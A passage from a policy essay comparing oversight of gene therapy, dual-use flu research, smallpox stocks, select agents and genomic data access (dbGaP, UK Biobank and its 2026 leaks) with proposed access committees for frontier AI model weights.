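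In August 2018 NIH went further and proposed ending the RAC's review of gene therapy altogether, calling this "a rational next step". The RAC formally ceased to exist in December 2019, when its successor, the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, first met. The new committee advises NIH on emerging technologies in general and does not review individual experiments.

Hammond (2020), in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, regretted the loss of the committee, which few people outside American science noticed. He pointed out that the RAC had also been the highest level of review for laboratory experiments, especially those with new kinds of risk, and had recommended changes to the national safety guidelines.

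NIH had the better case on routine gene therapy trials. Two national reviews of the same trial took up researchers' time, and by 2018 decades of results were available to draw on. Hammond's point about unusual laboratory experiments is harder to answer, because the FDA does not review those unless they lead to a product. The FDA also could not easily replace the RAC's public meetings, where anybody could hear experts disagree, because it examines trial applications largely in confidence. NIH could have kept those meetings for the few hard cases, as the Institute of Medicine recommended, with little burden on everyone else.

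### The bird flu papers

The NSABB advises the US government on dual-use research, meaning research that people could use for harm as well as good. It never had a steady flow of applications like the RAC's. Its best-known case began in October 2011, when two teams submitted papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*. H5N1 seldom infects people and does not spread easily between them, but it has killed a large share of those known to have caught it. Both teams had made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans.

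NIH had funded both studies. According to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, the board recommended in December that the journals leave out key details, because it feared bioterrorism and an accidental release. (CIDRAP is an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, and its director, Michael Osterholm, sat on the board.) The recommendation was not binding, but NIH agreed with it, and the two journals held the papers back.

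#### The missing channel for vetted readers

Under the board's plan, the public would get a shortened paper and selected scientists would get the withheld details, as National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* explains. Flu experts might need those details, for instance to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. In effect, the board was recommending an access committee for two sets of laboratory methods.

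*Science* and *Nature* agreed in principle, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, but only if the US government set up a way to share the missing material. No such system existed, and somebody would have had to hold the full papers, decide which scientists in which countries qualified, and stop those scientists from passing the details on. In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened flu experts, the two research leaders and others to discuss the case. They concluded that national and international law was too complex for anyone to create and regulate such a channel quickly, so publishing shortened papers was not workable. The NSABB's chair, Paul Keim, attended and was reportedly disappointed with the meeting's recommendation to publish in full.

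This part of the case bears most directly on AI models. The experts had agreed on a sensible compromise, but it depended on an institution nobody had built, and the decision about the papers could not be put off until one existed. A committee that wants to give vetted researchers access to hosted weights would be in a similar position if it had no secure environment, no legal basis for choosing the researchers and no agreed criteria when the first difficult model appeared. It would then have to choose between approving too much and refusing everyone.

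#### The reversal

The authors revised their papers and supplied more data, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that all the voting members supported full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper, and that they voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's once it had undergone further scientific review and revision.

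The board said the papers still raised dual-use concerns, but the new information had changed its "risk/benefit calculation", MDedge reported. It no longer thought the papers would immediately enable someone to cause harm, and the benefits looked larger. Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, listed the evidence the members had considered, including advice from flu specialists, unpublished data on how the disease was spreading, and security information. He also noted that the findings could be applied directly to flu surveillance.

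The reversal was at least partly a case of experts changing their minds when they got better evidence, as a committee should. The members treated the two papers differently, which they would have had no reason to do if they had simply given in to pressure. But their options had also changed between December and March. The channel for vetted readers was gone, so a member who thought the details were useful to a few hundred specialists but dangerous in public could vote only to release them to everyone or to no one. Six members still thought Fouchier's paper was too risky to publish in the form they saw.

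According to NSABB (2012), the advice then went to the NIH Director and the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department was to consult the rest of the government. NIH announced on 20 April that it accepted both recommendations.

#### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier still could not send his revised paper to *Science* because the Dutch government considered sending it an export of sensitive technology, for which he needed a licence. CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that the Netherlands was still using export-control law to stop the submission on the day the US government dropped its formal opposition.

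The Dutch government granted the licence a week later, and *Science* published the paper in June. Erasmus Medical Center argued that basic research was exempt from the export rules, but a Dutch court ruled in 2013 that Fouchier had needed the licence. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the exemption applied.

The Dutch government, like the American government in its June 2026 order against Anthropic, found that export law was the quickest way to control something that had no physical form. In both cases a small number of officials could stop the release outright, which an expert board could not do. The bird flu experts had spent months on the risks and benefits but could only make recommendations. The Dutch officials, however, were applying rules that had been written mostly for goods and industrial technology and not designed for judging a scientific paper.

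### United States policy through 2026

The bird flu dispute prompted a series of American policies on dangerous research. The first came out on 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting. Others followed in 2014 and 2017, and a single policy from 2024 was due to replace them all on 6 May 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for the riskiest experiments and ordered a new policy. Within days, NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy. Universities had already prepared procedures to follow it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) raised the question of how they should interpret the order for current projects.

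The replacement did not appear until the summer of 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The ban covers research that meets two tests. The research must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful, helping it spread or recreating an extinct one. It must also be capable of causing serious harm to society, for instance by overwhelming hospitals. The policy can apply to any biological agent, whereas the older policies relied largely on lists of specified pathogens.

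A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers projects that might produce one of the seven outcomes. An agency may fund these only after an independent review body has considered whether they fall outside the ban.

#### How a doubtful project would get funding

Suppose a virologist wants federal money to test how well a new vaccine works against several strains of flu. She does not intend to make any strain more dangerous, but she thinks one of them might change as it grows in the laboratory.

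The researcher must first state in writing whether she thinks the work is dangerous or potentially dangerous. Because she has doubts, she writes a first analysis of the risks and benefits before applying, together with her university's review entity, a committee of at least five members with expertise in the life sciences. If the funding agency is interested, she and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to limit the risks. The plan must explain how she will avoid dangerous gain-of-function work altogether, and a proposal to do such work safely does not meet this requirement.

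The agency passes the papers to the independent review body, which should answer within 90 days. The body consists of officials and outside experts in fields including microbiology, clinical medicine, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. It must publish its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It makes a recommendation, and the agency decides. If the virologist gets her grant, the university committee checks at least once a year that she is following the plan. If the work at any point seems to meet the definition of dangerous research, she must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

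In urgent cases, such as an outbreak or a matter critical to national security, agency heads can request a faster review, which should take no more than 30 days.

The system depends heavily on the virologist's first answer. If she had declared the project harmless, it might never have reached the review body. The body may audit up to a quarter of such negative answers each year, and if one is false, the university can lose its existing grants and up to five years of federal life sciences funding. These penalties may push cautious scientists to avoid doubtful subjects, since they would be risking their colleagues' money as well as their own.

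The university committee has weaker safeguards against members' loyalty to their own institution than an ordinary biosafety committee, which must have two outsiders. Its members must have no conflicts of interest in the project under review, but the government only encourages universities to include people from the local community.

#### Delays and objections

Agencies were supposed to set up the national review body within 90 days, by 18 October 2026, but no one seems to have announced its members. The 2025 suspension continues until the new review mechanisms exist and agencies have issued their instructions. One part of the policy allows agencies 120 days to issue these instructions, to mid-November, and another allows 180, to mid-January 2027. In the meantime, no committee can review a project like the virologist's, and the delay has the same effect on the applicant as a refusal.

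Scientists disagree about the policy. The ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, called the policy's categories broad and warned that shutting down such research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safe facilities and training. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the ban. He reads it as ruling out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and he likes that experts will judge doubtful cases individually, since no list could foresee them all.

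Both sides have a point, and much depends on how strictly the review body decides what the ban covers. Nearly any experiment with a live virus could conceivably change the virus. The government tries to address this by counting only outcomes that relevant experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", but that still leaves the experts plenty of room to disagree. The review body could halt ordinary vaccine research if it is strict, or let the ban lapse in practice if it is lenient.

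*Senate Report 118-264* describes a Senate bill, the Risky Research Review Act, that would create an independent Life Sciences Research Security Board. The President would appoint its nine members: five scientists from outside the government, two national security experts, a biosafety expert and an executive director. The board would determine whether an agency may fund a high-risk project, so an agency could not simply overrule it. This would settle who is responsible, but it would also give nine presidential appointees a veto over funding in a whole field of science, and scientists who distrust the President would probably distrust the board too.

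The 2026 policy barely covers AI so far. Its ban excludes purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless the research involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. The ban can apply once somebody proposes to make such an agent in a laboratory. The White House science office is to convene a group to follow developments where AI and biology overlap.

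### Leverage, timing and private research

The RAC and the NSABB both gave advice that others were free to reject, but the people they advised were in different positions. A scientist who ignored the NIH Director's decision on an RAC case could lose the grants that kept a laboratory open. When the NSABB gave its advice on the bird flu papers, NIH had already spent the money, and the journals were private publishers that waited voluntarily. If one of them had published in January 2012, the board could have done nothing about it. An advisory committee can therefore be quite powerful if the official it advises has something the applicant needs.

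Timing made a similar difference. The RAC reviewed experiments before anyone had done them, so it could suggest a safer organism, a better-sealed laboratory or a smaller first step. By the time the NSABB became involved, the viruses existed, the teams knew how they had made them, and only the spread of the information was still undecided. A committee that reviews work early has to guess at the results and will sometimes hold up harmless research, as the strict early rules for *E. coli* did. But its errors are easier to correct. NIH could loosen a rule in 1980 that had turned out too strict in 1976, whereas nobody could have withdrawn Fouchier's methods once they were published.

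An access committee for frontier models would usually get involved at a stage between these points. The developer has already trained the model, as the flu teams had already made their viruses, so the committee can't affect whether the ability exists. It can still review a request before the requester gets anything, which is earlier than the NSABB saw the flu research. But wrongly approving a request for a copy of the weights would be as hard to undo as the publication of Fouchier's paper.

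American biologists have never closed the gap in oversight of private research. A footnote in the 2026 policy acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function work in the United States would require further legislation. Laboratories with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, although failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for federal money. Universities that receive federal funds must look for such work paid for by others and report it every year, but the policy does not clearly forbid it. NIH's draft biosafety policy is stricter on this point, because an institution that takes any NIH money would have to apply the safety rules to all its research in the field. A private laboratory with no federal funding would still be outside both policies, though separate federal rules on who may hold certain dangerous pathogens apply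 regardless of who pays.

In biology the gap is tolerable, if uncomfortable, because the government funds so much of the research that most laboratories want to stay eligible for grants. The gap would be much wider for frontier AI, because companies train these models with their own and their investors' money. A threat to withhold research grants would have very little effect on OpenAI or Anthropic.

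## Custody of smallpox virus and select agents

The RAC and the NSABB judged experiments and papers. Other bodies control who may hold dangerous pathogens, which is closer to deciding who may hold a model's weights. A committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) oversees research on the last official stocks of smallpox virus. In the United States, a federal programme registers the laboratories that keep any of several dozen pathogens and toxins, including private laboratories that take no federal money.

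### The WHO smallpox committee

Smallpox killed up to 30% of the people who caught it. A vaccination campaign had eradicated the disease by 1980. Officially, two laboratories still hold variola, the virus that causes smallpox, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the other at VECTOR, a Russian state research centre at Koltsovo in Siberia. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee dates from 1999 and oversees all research with live virus, safety inspections of both sites, sequencing of virus samples, and distribution of variola DNA to other researchers.

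WHO lists a chair, 16 members and one representative of each repository on the committee. The members come from every WHO region, and most have a background in virology, laboratory safety or public health. The chair, David Ulaeto, works at a British defence laboratory, and several others have worked for military or biodefence institutes. Another member, Inger Damon, used to run the CDC division responsible for the most dangerous pathogens. People with this knowledge would be hard to find elsewhere because so few laboratories handle such viruses. But members who have spent their careers on this kind of research may be inclined to see value in more of it.

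The two repositories propose the studies, and a scientific subcommittee decides whether to approve those that need live virus. The full committee discusses the research at its yearly meeting and reports to WHO's member states. The work must benefit public health, and any resulting vaccines, drugs or tests must be available to member states, according to the *Summary report of the 24th and 25th meetings* (2024). The committee also considers whether a study needs live virus. In 2024 it supported further work on rapid smallpox tests but wanted the repositories to use as little live virus as possible. All the live-virus proposals that the subcommittee approved for 2013–2014 extended existing approvals, WHO reported.

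A scientist in Nairobi with an idea for a smallpox drug would therefore presumably need one of the repositories to pursue the idea. She might be able to get some of the virus's DNA for her own laboratory. Miller's *7 recommendations on smallpox* describes a committee recommendation to let laboratories around the world work with fragments of up to 20% of the genome. Some researchers found this form of partial access controversial. WHO still had to approve the recommendation, since the committee only advises.

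WHO inspects each repository every two years. In April and May 2026, its inspectors spent five days in Atlanta reading documents, examining the facility and speaking to staff. WHO reported no problem that needed immediate correction, but asked for a plan to address the inspectors' other findings. Outside inspection is especially useful in Atlanta because CDC, which runs the repository there, also helps run the American programme that regulates pathogen laboratories.

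The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, decides whether the repositories should keep the virus. But the American and Russian governments control the freezers, and WHO could not take the virus from either. The arrangement works as long as both governments support it, which they may do partly because each likes having inspectors in the other's laboratory.

### The dispute over destroying the stocks

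WHO first planned to destroy both stocks in 1993. The United States and other developed countries pressed for a delay, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*. In 1996 the World Health Assembly set a new date of June 1999, but the stocks were not destroyed then either. The Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorised further "temporary" retention because the research was unfinished. In 2011 the United States wanted to keep the virus for another five years, and the Assembly put off the decision again. In 2024 it endorsed continued retention, with a review due by 2029.

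Supporters of retention argue that researchers still need the virus to develop treatments and tests. Nobody catches smallpox any more, so doctors cannot try a new drug on patients. The research has contributed to two smallpox drugs, tecovirimat, which the United States approved in 2018, and NIOCH-14, which Russia approved in 2022. WHO's *Progress reports* adds that member states saw benefits for emergencies involving mpox, a related disease with more than 124,000 confirmed cases between 2022 and 2024. The committee has advised by consensus that the repositories should keep the virus.

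The People's Health Movement (PHM), a network of health campaigners, has repeatedly called for the smallpox virus stocks to be destroyed. It cites the committee's judgment that developing safer vaccines required no live-virus studies beyond those already approved. Destroying the stocks would also remove the risk that an accident or theft at a repository brings smallpox back.

The case for keeping the smallpox virus seems stronger for drug research than for vaccine research. Each postponement of its destruction may have been reasonable, but 33 years after the first deadline, its retention can hardly be called temporary. A laboratory with a temporary copy of a model's weights could get repeated extensions in the same way, because there will usually be another useful study to do.

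The official count of two repositories also turned out to be wrong. In July 2014, government scientists clearing a cold-storage room on the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland, found six vials labelled as variola, apparently from the 1950s. CDC grew live virus from two and later destroyed all six. The WHO inspectors could not have found the vials because they visited only the laboratories known to have the virus. A register of model weights would likewise be incomplete if someone had forgotten a backup on an old server.

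### Registering a laboratory and its staff

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants. They include the viruses and bacteria that cause smallpox, anthrax, plague and foot-and-mouth disease. CDC and the US Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program, which began in 2003. An organisation must register before it possesses, uses or transfers a select agent, with limited exceptions, such as for a hospital that discovers one while testing a patient.

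A university that wants to study plague bacteria submits an application describing its building, the agents it wants, the planned work, and the rooms it will use, and naming everyone who will have access. Officials inspect the laboratory and, if it meets the rules, issue a certificate for that work. The university needs permission to add a room or change the purpose of the research, and must usually renew the certificate within three years.

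Registration can be slow. The programme had 15 new applications under review in 2024 and approved seven, including one from 2019. The applicant may have caused some of that delay, since a high-security laboratory takes time to build and equip. Still, a process that takes years would be nearly useless for a frontier model that others may match within a year.

Everyone on the university's list also needs a security risk assessment, in which the FBI searches electronic records for anything that would bar the person from select agents under federal law. Approval lasts three years. In 2024 the FBI identified 18 people as barred. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had been convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, three used illegal drugs, and one was under indictment. The last was barred under a provision covering people whom a court or similar authority has found mentally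 unfit. Four people appealed, and all four lost.

In the same year the programme granted 4,210 approvals, so fewer than one applicant in 200 failed. The check may still be useful, because people who expect to fail may never apply. Unlike a committee, the FBI applies a fixed list, so two people with the same record should get the same answer, and nobody considers whether a conviction from 20 years ago still matters. The check gives more assurance than Anthropic's rule for its upper tiers, under which an organisation attests that it has background checks.

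### Transfers, inspections and penalties

If the university wants a strain of plague from another laboratory, it must get the programme's approval before the laboratory ships it. Only the recipient must be registered. About a third of the transfers that officials approved in 2024 came from unregistered senders, which were either abroad or had found the agent in a diagnostic sample.

Inspectors can arrive unannounced. If they find serious failings, the university can agree to a corrective plan that the programme monitors. If it does not, it has 30 days to fix the problems or risk losing its registration. When there is a danger to health or safety, officials can suspend all or part of the registration, so a fault in one laboratory does not have to close the others. They can refer serious breaches to investigators, who may seek fines, and refer possible crimes to the FBI.

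The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) published its latest annual figures, for 2024, in September 2025.

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 230 |
| People approved for access | 8,902 |
| People refused after the FBI check | 18 |
| Transfers approved | 231 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases | 273 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

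A release includes any incident that exposes a worker, such as a needle injury or a spill. Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the 273, and nobody fell ill from any of them. In one of the nine losses, the laboratory recovered the missing material. The other eight were record-keeping problems, such as failing to note that staff had used up or destroyed a sample.

These figures are more reassuring about accidents than about theft. Someone could take a little of a bacterial culture and grow more elsewhere, and the inventory would still appear complete. The programme also told the FBI about two discoveries of agents that were outside registered space or not listed in the inventory, a smaller version of the NIH problem. A proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) would have added a requirement to report such discoveries.

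### The anthrax letters and the insider problem

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Justice Department and the FBI closed the case in February 2010, having concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. He died in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence.

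If the FBI was right, the attacker handled anthrax as part of his job and didn't need to break into a laboratory. The security risk assessments began only after the attacks, under rules issued in 2002 and 2003. But even a strict records check would do little about an established scientist with no criminal record, because past records don't show what a trusted employee will later decide to do.

The scientific evidence against Ivins centred on a flask of spores labelled RMR-1029. Investigators found four mutations in the spores from the letters and looked for them in 947 stored samples. Eight had all four. CIDRAP's *NRC* reported that all eight were said to have originated in the flask, although one came from another laboratory. In a summary quoted in Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010), the Justice Department said the spores from the letters were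 conclusively linked to a batch that Ivins had created and maintained.

A National Academies panel that reviewed the science at the FBI's request was less sure. It accepted that the letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax but found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). The spores were consistent with the flask, but someone must have grown at least one further batch from it, and the data did not exclude other sources, Good Morning America reported. The panel also rejected the claim that only Ivins had the necessary skills. Experts had given it estimates ranging from two days to several months for preparing the spores, according to Arab News, so it could not say much about the attacker's skill.

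The panel did not consider whether Ivins was guilty, and the FBI also relied on ordinary detective work. The panel's doubts weaken the case against Ivins more than the case that an insider was responsible. Laboratories used the Ames strain for research, so someone with laboratory access remains the most likely source, though the panel's findings do not prove this.

The government later tightened the rules for Tier 1 agents, those it considers most open to deliberate misuse. Executive Order 13546 of 2010 called for security that matches the risk without unduly hindering legitimate research. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents, about half of those registered, must now assess each person's suitability before giving access and keep assessing it afterwards. A colleague or supervisor may notice a change that a records check would miss, but suspicion can fall on the wrong person. The Justice Department's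 *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes how investigators eliminated an earlier suspect, the scientist Steven Hatfill.

### Comparison with model weights

The controls on select agents would suit weights delivered to a named holder fairly well. Few organisations could protect a frontier model well, so a government could probably register and inspect them all. It could approve the site and each employee separately, and require permission before the holder passed the weights to anyone else. It could also limit each registration to certain work. A laboratory registered to study a model's internals would then need an amendment before retraining the model to find software flaws.

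Copying is a much bigger problem with weights than with pathogens. A thief who steals bacteria needs skill, equipment and time to grow more, but a copied file works at once. Inspectors would struggle to detect the theft because the original file stays in place, and they would have the same difficulty under Belfield's plan. A leak would also be harder to trace. The anthrax investigators could compare mutations, but copies of a weights file are identical unless the developer has marked each holder's version.

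People can also use a model remotely. Nobody can experiment on variola remotely without the repository's staff, so whoever controls the freezer largely controls the research. A holder of weights can serve thousands of users over the internet, and registering the holder would not determine who those users should be. The select agent programme checks fewer than 9,000 people, whereas OpenAI has promised access to 200,000 academics. An FBI check on each academic would be out of proportion to the risk of an ordinary API account.

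Custody also works better when there is no other source. Variola no longer circulates in nature, so controlling the known stocks does much to limit access. Many other select agents do circulate, and in 2024 the programme received 1,484 reports of laboratories identifying one in samples, mostly from patients and animals. Open weights are likewise a source of AI models outside custody, but a downloaded model is ready to use, while isolating and growing a pathogen from a sick animal still takes expertise.

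Smallpox is becoming harder to control by guarding vials. According to WHO, the committee noted in 2021 that a laboratory had rebuilt the virus that causes COVID-19 from its genetic sequence before the laboratory's country had reported a case. Scientists have also published variola's sequence, so destroying both stocks would not rule out the virus's return. Variola would be considerably harder to rebuild because its genome is about six times as long, and the work would still take a skilled team and a laboratory.

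## Committees that release genomic data

Human genomic data is more like model weights than a pathogen is, because both are computer files that people can copy. Since the 2000s, committees have decided which researchers may have genomic files. According to *From the principles of genomic data sharing* (Shabani, Knoppers and Borry, 2015), these data access committees are usually independent of the researchers who collected the data. Both kinds of file are hard to get back after a leak. A genomic leak mainly threatens the privacy of the people whose DNA and medical records are in the file, whereas a stolen model could harm people who have no connection to it.

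### A request to dbGaP

NIH runs dbGaP, the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, which holds genetic and health data from many of the studies it funds. For example, a cardiologist at a university might want data from a study whose participants agreed only to research on heart disease.

A researcher applies as the named investigator, describes what she will do with the data and lists the colleagues at her university who will use it. A collaborator at another university has to apply separately. An official authorized to sign for her university then signs the request too, so the university shares responsibility for how her team behaves.

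The request goes to a data access committee of NIH staff. The committee mainly checks whether her project fits the participants' consent, which the institution that supplied the data had to certify. A study of heart failure fits, but the committee should refuse a study of diabetes, however good her science is. It doesn't rank her project against others, because giving her the data doesn't stop anyone else from using it.

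The agreement she and the university accept forbids them to pass the data on. Access usually lasts a year, after which she must report her progress, including any publications, and either ask for a renewal or close the project and destroy her copies. If her team breaks the rules, NIH can suspend or end its access.

The consent test makes this work manageable because participants have already set the limits, and the committee only has to compare each request with the consent form. An AI access committee would have no equivalent, since no consent form limits what a model may be used for. Someone would have to list each model's permitted uses before the committee could decide requests this quickly.

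### Delays and differences between committees

Even a review that applies a narrow test can take months. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, published in 2014, surveyed researchers, 80 of whom had used dbGaP. Thirty said their first application had taken less than three months from starting it to receiving the data, and another 30 said three to four months. Researchers who had applied again reported much the same waits, so experience did not seem to speed up the process.

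Part of the delay comes from the applicant's own institution. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (2019) reports that a straightforward application for cancer data took the University of California, Santa Cruz, two to three months on average, and that the university's lawyers had to review the terms. A request to a Canadian partner took more than six months and needed approval from Canada's finance ministry, because the Canadians thought an American surveillance law, the Patriot Act, prevented them from sending raw data to California.

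Committees can be faster when they share paperwork. Dementias Platform UK lets researchers apply through one portal to studies that each have their own committee. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* (2020) gives a target of 28 days for a committee's answer. The median response time was 28 days and the mean was 40, so some requests took much longer. The platform treats a request as closed if a committee has not replied within 200 days. For data already on the portal, researchers usually get access within 24 hours of the agreement being signed.

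A genetic dataset will still be useful in ten years, so such waits are less of a problem for its users than they would be for users of a new frontier model.

Committees also work quite differently from one another. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* reports a survey of committee members around the world about their procedures.

| Question | Answers |
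|---|---|
| Who reviews a request? | One member may do so at 11% of committees, a few members at 52%, the full committee at 37% |
| How does the committee decide? | Unanimously at 41%, by majority at 41%, by the chair's decision at 15% |
| How many requests arrive each month? | Fewer than 10 at 57%, 10 to 100 at nearly 26%, more than 100 at 17% |

A doubtful request is presumably more likely to be approved where a majority is enough than where a single member can block it. The survey can't confirm this, because it covered procedures and did not test whether different committees would reach the same decision on the same request. An AI committee could easily test its own consistency by sending some requests to two panels.

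The 2014 survey found a similar spread in how closely universities scrutinized the use of dbGaP data. Of the 80 users, 13 had needed approval from a full ethics board and 30 had gone through a quicker ethics review. Another 16 said their institution had waived approval, and 12 said it had never required any. These differences did not depend significantly on the type of institution.

### UK Biobank's access rules

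UK Biobank is a charity that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers recruited between 2006 and 2010. More than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data, according to *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*. The charity's access criteria are broader than dbGaP's. Any genuine researcher from a university, charity, government or company may use the data for health-related research in the public interest, and the same terms apply to researchers in Britain and abroad.

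UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) describes how applicants are vetted. An institution must have a record of legitimate health research and be in a country not under British, American or EU sanctions. Staff check each researcher's background and affiliation. Ethicists from the Ethox centre in Oxford review applications, and an Access Committee led by UK Biobank's board can send difficult ones to an ethics committee or a group of participants. The institution then signs a standard, non-negotiable three-year contract.

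Unlike the Stanford proposal, the scheme continues oversight after approval. Institutions report every year who has access and whether they are following the contract. Staff compare published papers with the approved project and check that the authors include the registered researchers. UK Biobank calls the yearly declarations a "real-time mechanism" for oversight, but they are made only once a year and depend on the institution's honesty.

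The Access Committee used to approve specific data for a specific question. From 2016 to 2017 it began to allow exploratory projects with much broader datasets, because researchers looking for unknown genetic links can't say in advance what data they need. The change was sensible for science, but it became harder to notice when a researcher was no longer keeping to the approved purpose. An AI committee would face the same problem with a safety researcher who wants to examine a model's weights without knowing what she will find.

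### From downloads to a hosted platform

In its first years, UK Biobank let approved researchers download its data with names and addresses removed. It built a hosted platform because the complete genomes of 500,000 people took up several petabytes (millions of gigabytes), which made downloads impractical. Security later became the main reason for using the platform.

| Period | Where researchers worked | What they could take away |
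|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2021 | On their own computers | The approved data |
| 2021 to August 2024 | On the platform for complete genomes, and on either for most other data | Most data except complete genomes |
| August 2024 to April 2026 | On the platform, with some exemptions | Results, which nobody checked before download |
| Planned reopening | On the platform | Nothing at first, then results that have passed a check |

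The move in 2024 did little about the copies that researchers already had. More than 4,000 projects had downloaded data, and the about 3,000 still running could keep their copies until their contracts ended. By 2026, roughly 700 institutions with expired contracts had not confirmed that they had deleted the data. Some had probably deleted it without filling in the form, but UK Biobank had no way to know which. UK Biobank now plans to audit these institutions, as the contract allows.

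The platform also had no system for checking what researchers took out. Scientists need to take results away to publish them, and a file labelled "results" can contain people's records. In 2025 UK Biobank, NHS England and the government had agreed to keep family doctors' records off the platform until it had such a system, but the rest of the health data stayed available without one.

### The leaks of 2026

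On 14 March 2026, The Guardian reported that researchers had accidentally put UK Biobank data online dozens of times. Journals often require scientists to publish their computer code, and some researchers had uploaded data along with it. One file held millions of hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal notices to have such files removed.

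UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins (2026), told participants there was no evidence that anyone had been "unwillingly identified". The Guardian had found one volunteer's hospital records using little more than a month and year of birth and details of a major operation. The volunteer had agreed to the test, so Collins's statement could still be true. But it offers little reassurance, because a colleague or former spouse might know the same facts.

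A month later an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, told UK Biobank that somebody was selling its data on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found three listings that appeared to offer participants' records, and at least one seemed to cover all 500,000 people. Alibaba removed the listings, and nobody is believed to have bought the data.

UK Biobank could trace the listings because it gives different projects different codes for the same participants. A screenshot was sometimes enough to show which project a record had come from. Developers could similarly mark each holder's copy of a model's weights so that a leaked copy could be traced. This method can give conflicting results, however. One UK Biobank screenshot matched a project at a Beijing hospital, but the dataset connected with that listing matched a different project in Shanghai, and investigators could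 not explain why.

In the two clearer cases, the hospitals said that someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account. One was a postgraduate researcher and the other a temporary employee. UK Biobank believes that the people responsible altered the data to export it as results. It could not verify most of what the hospitals told it. If their accounts are right, the Access Committee had never vetted the people who took the data, so its vetting was irrelevant in both cases. UK Biobank banned the institutions, which gives other hospitals a reason to watch their staff but also punishes colleagues who did nothing wrong.

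These cases don't show that Chinese researchers are especially likely to leak data. One in five successful applications had come from China, a share that worried intelligence officials in 2025. UK Biobank also found the listings by searching a Chinese marketplace, where most sellers would be Chinese. The accidental uploads were a separate problem, and banning one country would not have stopped scientists elsewhere from making the same mistake.

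#### Closing the platform

Murray (2026) told MPs on 23 April, in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, that the government had asked UK Biobank to suspend the platform. Researchers lost access that morning, some mid-analysis, and wrote in about missed thesis deadlines and delayed projects. UK Biobank initially expected to reopen it in early May.

In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026) later promised to reopen the platform in phases from September, with access only for researchers and institutions that had completed their training, reports and deletions. The platform was still closed around the beginning of November, and the organisations that supply the health records had not yet approved its return, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*. The planned controls included two-factor login and automatic logout after 15 minutes.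 These would prevent the use of stolen passwords more reliably than they would prevent colleagues from willingly sharing an account. In mid-November the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported that UK Biobank would also vet researchers and institutions more thoroughly and punish breaches more severely.

The platform did let UK Biobank stop everyone's work within a morning, which it could never do with downloaded data. That power is valuable in an emergency, but more than 20,000 researchers then waited over six months because of the actions of a few people. Output checks in place before April might have spared them most of that wait.

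Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes from the case that oversight has to continue after approval, with audit logs and institutions that are accountable for what happens to the data. He would also keep the review before access. This seems right, and it applies to model weights too.

The size of model weights makes them easier to protect than the health tables that leaked. Those tables were small compared with the complete genomes, which UK Biobank never let anyone download. A frontier model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, so a limit on the size of outgoing files would catch a crude attempt to copy it, though a thief could still take it in small pieces over time.

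### New security rules and the bar on certain countries

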